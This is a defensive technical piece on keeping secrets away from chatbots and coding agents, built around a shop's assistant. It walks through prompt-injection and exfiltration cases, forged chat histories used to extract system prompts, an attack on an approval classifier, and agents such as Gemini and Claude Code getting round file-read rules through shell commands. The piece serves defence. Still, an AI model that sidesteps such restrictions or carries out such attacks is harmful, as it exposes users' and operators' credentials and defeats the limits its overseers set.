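The software around a model can leak secrets too. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands, and users can tell it not to ask again about a particular command. When they did, it saved the exact command in a settings file, including any password in it. According to iTnews' *“Don't ask again” in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, the security company Apiiro searched public code on GitHub and found 104,185 copies of this file. Of these, 1,122 contained at least one real secret, and the 1,379 distinct secrets included 379 database passwords.

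Apiiro got the same result with two recent Claude models and attributed the problem to Claude Code itself, so training the model to refuse more often would not have helped. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the program tells version control to ignore the file, which means developers must have published these copies by hand. Scanning for secrets would have caught many of them, but two widely used scanners both missed 215 of the 1,122 files, or 19%.

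Developers usually put credentials within an assistant's reach because the assistant needs them to work. Radware's *The New .env* found that in two-thirds of the projects that leaked a credential through an instruction file written for coding agents, the credential appeared nowhere else in the documentation. Radware explains that a made-up example key would be enough for a human reader, but the agent needs a real one. Official documentation for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, often tells developers to put credentials in configuration files. TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025* reports that GitGuardian links this practice to more than 24,000 exposed secrets.

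These are developers' tools, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a public chatbot leaks. But the shop's developers put the database password in an environment variable for the same reason.

### Doing without a code tool

The most complete defence is to give the assistant no code tool if its job doesn't need one. The shop's customers mostly want to know where an order is or how much they have spent. The developers could write a function for each task and let the model call only those. A function that adds up a year's orders can't list a directory, print environment variables or show running processes, whatever a customer asks.

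Even a tool with a narrow purpose needs safeguards against how the model uses it. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) built a test chatbot for a water-bottle shop, with a tool for notifying staff in one Slack channel. The attacker tried to make it post a malicious link in a different channel, visible to the whole organisation. Across 11 models, attacks sent as ordinary user messages succeeded in about 37% of trials, and a stricter system prompt made almost no difference. Success rates ranged from close to zero for OpenAI's models to 100% for Google's.

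Rewriting the tool's instructions reduced the success of such attacks by 40% to 75%. Having the server set the sensitive values is more reliable. If the shop's software takes the account number from the customer's login, the model cannot supply someone else's. With the same approach, the server would have set the Slack channel in advance.

### Credentials outside the container

Some assistants do need to run code that uses a protected service. A credential proxy lets them do so without holding the password. The proxy is a separate program outside the container, and a request passes through it in four steps:

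1. Code in the container sends the proxy a request with no password in it.
2. The proxy identifies the chat session from the connection and checks whether that session may make the request.
3. If so, the proxy adds the password and forwards the request to the database.
4. The proxy removes anything sensitive from the database's reply and returns the rest to the container.

Printing the environment variables now reveals at most the proxy's address. The check in step 2 matters as much as keeping the password out of those variables, because if the proxy forwarded every query, a customer could still get the assistant to fetch all the shop's orders without seeing the password. The proxy should therefore accept only queries about the current customer, and the database should enforce the same limit in case the proxy has a bug.

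A simpler arrangement works if the code needs only a small amount of data. The server can copy the customer's own orders into the container before the code runs, so the code does not need to contact the database.

Security researchers give similar advice about coding agents. In *19 posts tagged “johann-rehberger”*, Willison endorses the researcher Johann Rehberger's recommendations of August 2026, which include keeping home directories, login keys and cloud credentials away from the software that runs an agent. Docker, which makes container software, describes a malicious script that looked for coding agents installed on a developer's computer and used them to search for secrets. The script's author didn't have to write a search program, because the agents already had permission to read anything the developer could.

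### Short-lived and narrow tokens

If a credential has to enter the container, it should grant as little access as possible for as short a time as possible. A token is a credential that a server issues for a limited purpose, such as reading one customer's orders for ten minutes. Someone who copies that token at a random moment has five minutes on average to use it.

Ordinary credentials last much longer. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that their owners hadn't revoked 64% of them. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) covers Hush Security's study of around 82,000 configuration files. Of the credentials with a defined expiry policy, 80% did not expire by default. Of the credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace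 or database. Hush did not test the credentials, so some may have stopped working.

For a public chatbot, narrowing a credential's scope probably helps more than shortening its lifetime. An attacker who is still in the chat can have the container use a token straight away, or start a new conversation to get another. A short lifetime mainly helps against people who find the token later in a log, a shared conversation or a published file. If a developer can't narrow a credential, Willison suggests connecting it to a non-production account with a strict spending limit, which at least caps the loss.

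Moving a password to a proxy doesn't undo earlier leaks. Hush looked at 7,681 configurations with credentials and found 243 in which a developer had deleted a secret from the current file but left it in the version history. The shop should replace its database password when it installs the proxy, because an old chat may already contain the current one.

### A container with less to find

A container image is the template for new containers. A minimal image leaves out everything the assistant's tasks don't require, such as internal source code, deployment scripts and staff documentation. The blogger who explored ChatGPT in June 2024 could copy the sandbox's web server because its source files were on the same machine as the users' code. If OpenAI had run that server elsewhere, the blogger couldn't have copied it with the same requests.

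Restricting a file's permissions is a weaker defence than leaving the file out, which protects it even from an attacker with root access. Park reports that only the root user could open the web server's folder in ChatGPT's sandbox, but he also obtained the server's source code through conversation. In Copilot, Eye Security gained root access through a flaw in a startup script.

A fresh container for each session removes what earlier users left behind. In the 2023 tests of GPT-4's code tool, a file from one conversation was still present in another. Resetting the container also stops programs an attacker has left running. Park showed that hidden instructions could make ChatGPT start a background program that replaced the links in a user's documents. OpenAI's sandbox stopped such programs when the session ended, but a session could last several hours. An operator can shorten sessions or forbid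 background programs, which was one of Park's recommendations.

Linux can also hide other users' processes, so that code in the container can list only the programs it started itself. This would have removed the clue that led the blogger to the web server's name. The protection is minor, because file names and open network connections can reveal the same program. Moving the program to another machine removes all three clues.

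### Services and network routes

Containers often share a service such as the shop's package mirror. An operator should make sure that every credential the containers hold gives them read-only access to these services, because ChatGPT's shared package service let a container in one account leave data for a container in another.

Network limits are meant to make internal addresses useless to an attacker and to stop hidden instructions from sending data elsewhere, but they do not stop the assistant from telling the user a fact in the chat. They work best if the container can reach only the few services its tasks require. Name resolution needs the same restriction, because Check Point Research reported that it provided a hidden route, since closed, out of ChatGPT's container.

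A list of permitted websites can also fail if an attacker can receive data through one of them. Willison describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Antigravity's browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included one where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. Instructions hidden on a web page could therefore make the tool send credentials to an attacker through that site.

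### Enforcing the limits in one place

Another common mistake is to restrict one tool when another can reach the same data. In PromptArmor's demonstration, Antigravity's file-reading tools couldn't open a file of credentials because the project's settings excluded it from version control. Gemini, the model inside Antigravity, then opened the file with a shell command, which the restriction didn't cover. Claude Code got around a rule in the same way when it printed jankovd's secrets.

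*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's actions, in which every tool passes through a common permission layer. The model only proposes an action. The host application checks it against its permission settings, asks the user for approval if necessary, and records the decision and the result. The same process applies to local tools, plugins, outside tool servers and helper agents. Jin and colleagues state that the design does not formally guarantee safety and still depends on securely written tools.

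A permission layer decides whether a command may run, but an approved command can still print any password it can read. The layer can also make bad decisions. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, uses a classifier to approve or block commands without asking the user. Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on this mode that runs malicious code from a downloaded archive. In a few runs, the classifier allowed the malicious program to start, then blocked Claude's command to stop it. Removing credentials from the chatbot's environment beforehand limits the damage when the permission layer is wrong.

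### Tool results, errors and response schemas

The application controls what the model receives from a tool. The shop's order lookup currently passes on the database's whole reply, although the customer needs only a delivery date and a status. If it returned only those two fields, an attacker exploiting the weakness that Quarkslab's testers used would learn much less, even if the shop didn't recognise the request as malicious.

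The application should also replace detailed errors with general ones before they reach the model. Park recommends handling errors at every stage between the sandbox and the user, so that a mistake in one layer doesn't pass through the rest. In mid-2024, one spreadsheet produced only a stock failure notice in ChatGPT. By December, the same spreadsheet produced an error that ChatGPT could explain, so OpenAI may have repaired one of those stages.

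A response schema is a fixed list of the fields that a reply may contain and the values each may take. The server should set it and discard anything that doesn't fit, because a schema that exists only in the model's instructions is another request the model may ignore. The number of possible replies limits how much information one of them can carry. If an order reply has five possible statuses and 30 possible delivery dates, there are 150 combinations, and the maximum is:

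log₂ 150 ≈ 7.2 bits

A free-text reply of 500 characters could carry more than 2,000 bits, even with only letters and spaces.

Even with a limit on how much each reply can reveal, a model can leak a secret over several replies. A random 16-character password contains about 105 bits of information, so a model that knew it could in principle encode it in the statuses and dates of 15 replies. Having the server fill in both fields from the database, so that the model only selects which order to show, prevents this. A schema with a free-text field offers much less protection, as Praetorian showed by extracting a system prompt through the fields of a form.

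Most shops will still want the chatbot to write ordinary sentences. They can put order information in fixed fields and keep free text for conversation, as long as the model's context contains nothing secret.

### Chat histories that visitors can forge

Data in the browser is the easiest for an attacker to obtain because reading it doesn't require persuading the model. Kaya and colleagues studied 17 plugins, which are ready-made chatbots that owners add to their websites. The most popular one placed details of the chatbot's active tools in the web page, and its network traffic contained each tool's inputs and raw results. Four other plugins sent the system prompt to the browser in plain text. Another, on more than 130 sites, exposed the owner's OpenAI key, which anyone could have used at the owner's expense.

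The study's main finding is that visitors can forge the chat history in some chatbot plugins. A website's server doesn't automatically remember earlier messages, so some plugins have the browser send the whole conversation with each new message. If the server doesn't check this history, a visitor can add a reply in which the chatbot agrees to reveal its instructions, or even a message that appears to come from the operator.

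*Wild Chatbots*, an early poster on the project by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, covered 20 plugins on 3,094 websites. Eight, on more than 1,500 sites, failed to verify the conversation history. Three, on more than 500 sites, exposed their system prompts in requests from the browser. Three, on more than 250 university sites, exposed documents that administrators had uploaded, some of which might contain non-public information such as email addresses. The later paper, which used a different web crawl and a revised selection of plugins, also found eight that failed to verify the history, but on about 8,000 sites.

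Kaya and colleagues tested the consequences on 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin.

| What the researchers sent | Chatbots that revealed their system prompt |
|---|---|
| A plain request | 1% |
| A request after a forged message from the chatbot | 55% |
| A request after a forged message from the operator | 56% |

At least one of the two forged messages worked on 73% of the chatbots. The researchers had no access to the real prompts, so they counted a reply as a success if it had at least three sentences that looked like instructions. The chatbots may have invented some of these. The large gap in success between the plain request and the forged messages is still good evidence that the forgery made a difference. The harm was often small, since 76% of the extracted prompts were minor variations on public templates and contained nothing sensitive.

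This flaw undermines the training that teaches models to rank instructions, because that training depends on the application labelling each message correctly. Here, a visitor could label their own message as the operator's. A developer who had paid for a more resistant model would have lost much of its benefit because of an error in ordinary web code.

The simplest way to stop visitors from altering the chat history is to keep it on the server and accept only their newest message. Alternatively, the server can add a digital signature, a code that it calculates from the message and a secret key. A visitor without the key can't produce a valid signature for an altered message. The signature should cover the whole conversation in order, because someone could otherwise delete a refusal or copy a signed reply from another chat.

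Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the developers of all eight plugins in October 2024. The developer of the most popular plugin, used on about half of the affected sites, moved its chat history to the server by December. Another developer replied that some customers' workflows depended on changing messages, and added only a warning in the logs. The other six had not fixed the flaw when the paper appeared.

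### Redesigning the shop's assistant

The shop's developers first replace the database password, in case someone already has it. They then write three functions, which list a customer's orders, give an order's delivery status and add up spending over a period. The functions run on the shop's server, which takes the account number from the login. They use a read-only database account, and the database limits each query to the logged-in customer's orders.

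The only job that still needs Python is reading the spreadsheets that business customers upload to reorder products, because the layouts vary too much for a fixed function. Each upload gets a new container with the necessary public packages already installed, so the container no longer needs the package mirror or any network connection. The image contains none of the shop's own code. The server copies in the spreadsheet, collects a list of product numbers and quantities, checks that they are valid, and deletes the container.

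The developers remove staff notes from the searchable help articles and server names from the system prompt. They limit each tool's results to the fields customers need and replace detailed error messages with a reference number. The server keeps the chat history and sends the browser only the text of each reply.

| Request | Original assistant | Redesigned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A direct question about the database server | Usually a refusal | No name to reveal |
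| A plain-English request for the machine's files | Scripts and settings | Standard Linux and Python files, and the customer's own upload |
| Help with a fault that involves the environment variables | Possibly the database password | Generic settings |
| A search through everything that came in this afternoon | Possibly other customers' orders | The customer's own orders |
| A question about an order history that won't load | The server's name, from an error | An apology and a reference number |
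| An order as raw JSON | All the fields in the database's reply | The delivery date and status |
| Gradual escalation over many turns | Any of the disclosures above | Nothing beyond what a direct request would give |
| Many small questions about installed components | A map of a container that can open the database | A map of a container that can open nothing |

The chatbot may still invent a directory listing for a customer who has no access to a code tool, and the customer may report it to the shop. The developers can now dismiss such reports with more confidence, but should check that nobody has added a credential since the redesign. An automated test could start a container before each release, list everything that code running inside it can read, and compare the result with an approved list.

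### What the redesign leaves

The product depends on some facts staying visible. A business customer whose spreadsheet fails may need to know which file formats the assistant supports. The model also needs its three function descriptions, which a customer may be able to extract. An attacker who steals a customer's login can see that customer's orders, as they could on the shop's website.

The assistant's behaviour also provides clues about its environment. A customer can discover the container's time limit by uploading a large spreadsheet, and can use the kinds of file that fail to guess which library reads them. Slow replies at a particular hour may suggest that the database is running a backup. To remove these clues completely, a shop would have to make every reply take the same time and every failure look the same, and few shops would consider that worthwhile.

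The redesign also makes the assistant less flexible. With Python and the whole database, it could answer unforeseen questions, such as how a customer's spending on gifts had changed since she moved house. Now it can answer only from the order list, and each new kind of question may require a developer to add a field or a function. A coding assistant would lose far more under the same restrictions, but its operator can still keep shared credentials out of the container and give each user a separate container.

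Each new part also needs maintenance. A credential proxy holds passwords that the containers no longer have, which makes it a more valuable target, and if it fails, every tool behind it stops working. Small operators may struggle with this. Kaya and colleagues checked 200 of the websites in their study and found that 37 displayed a chatbot that didn't work. Of those, 30 used plugins that required the owner to manage the connection to the model's provider. Often the owner's OpenAI account had run out of credit. A business in that position is unlikely to maintain a proxy and a token service, but it can choose a chatbot that doesn't run code and connect it only to information it would publish anyway.
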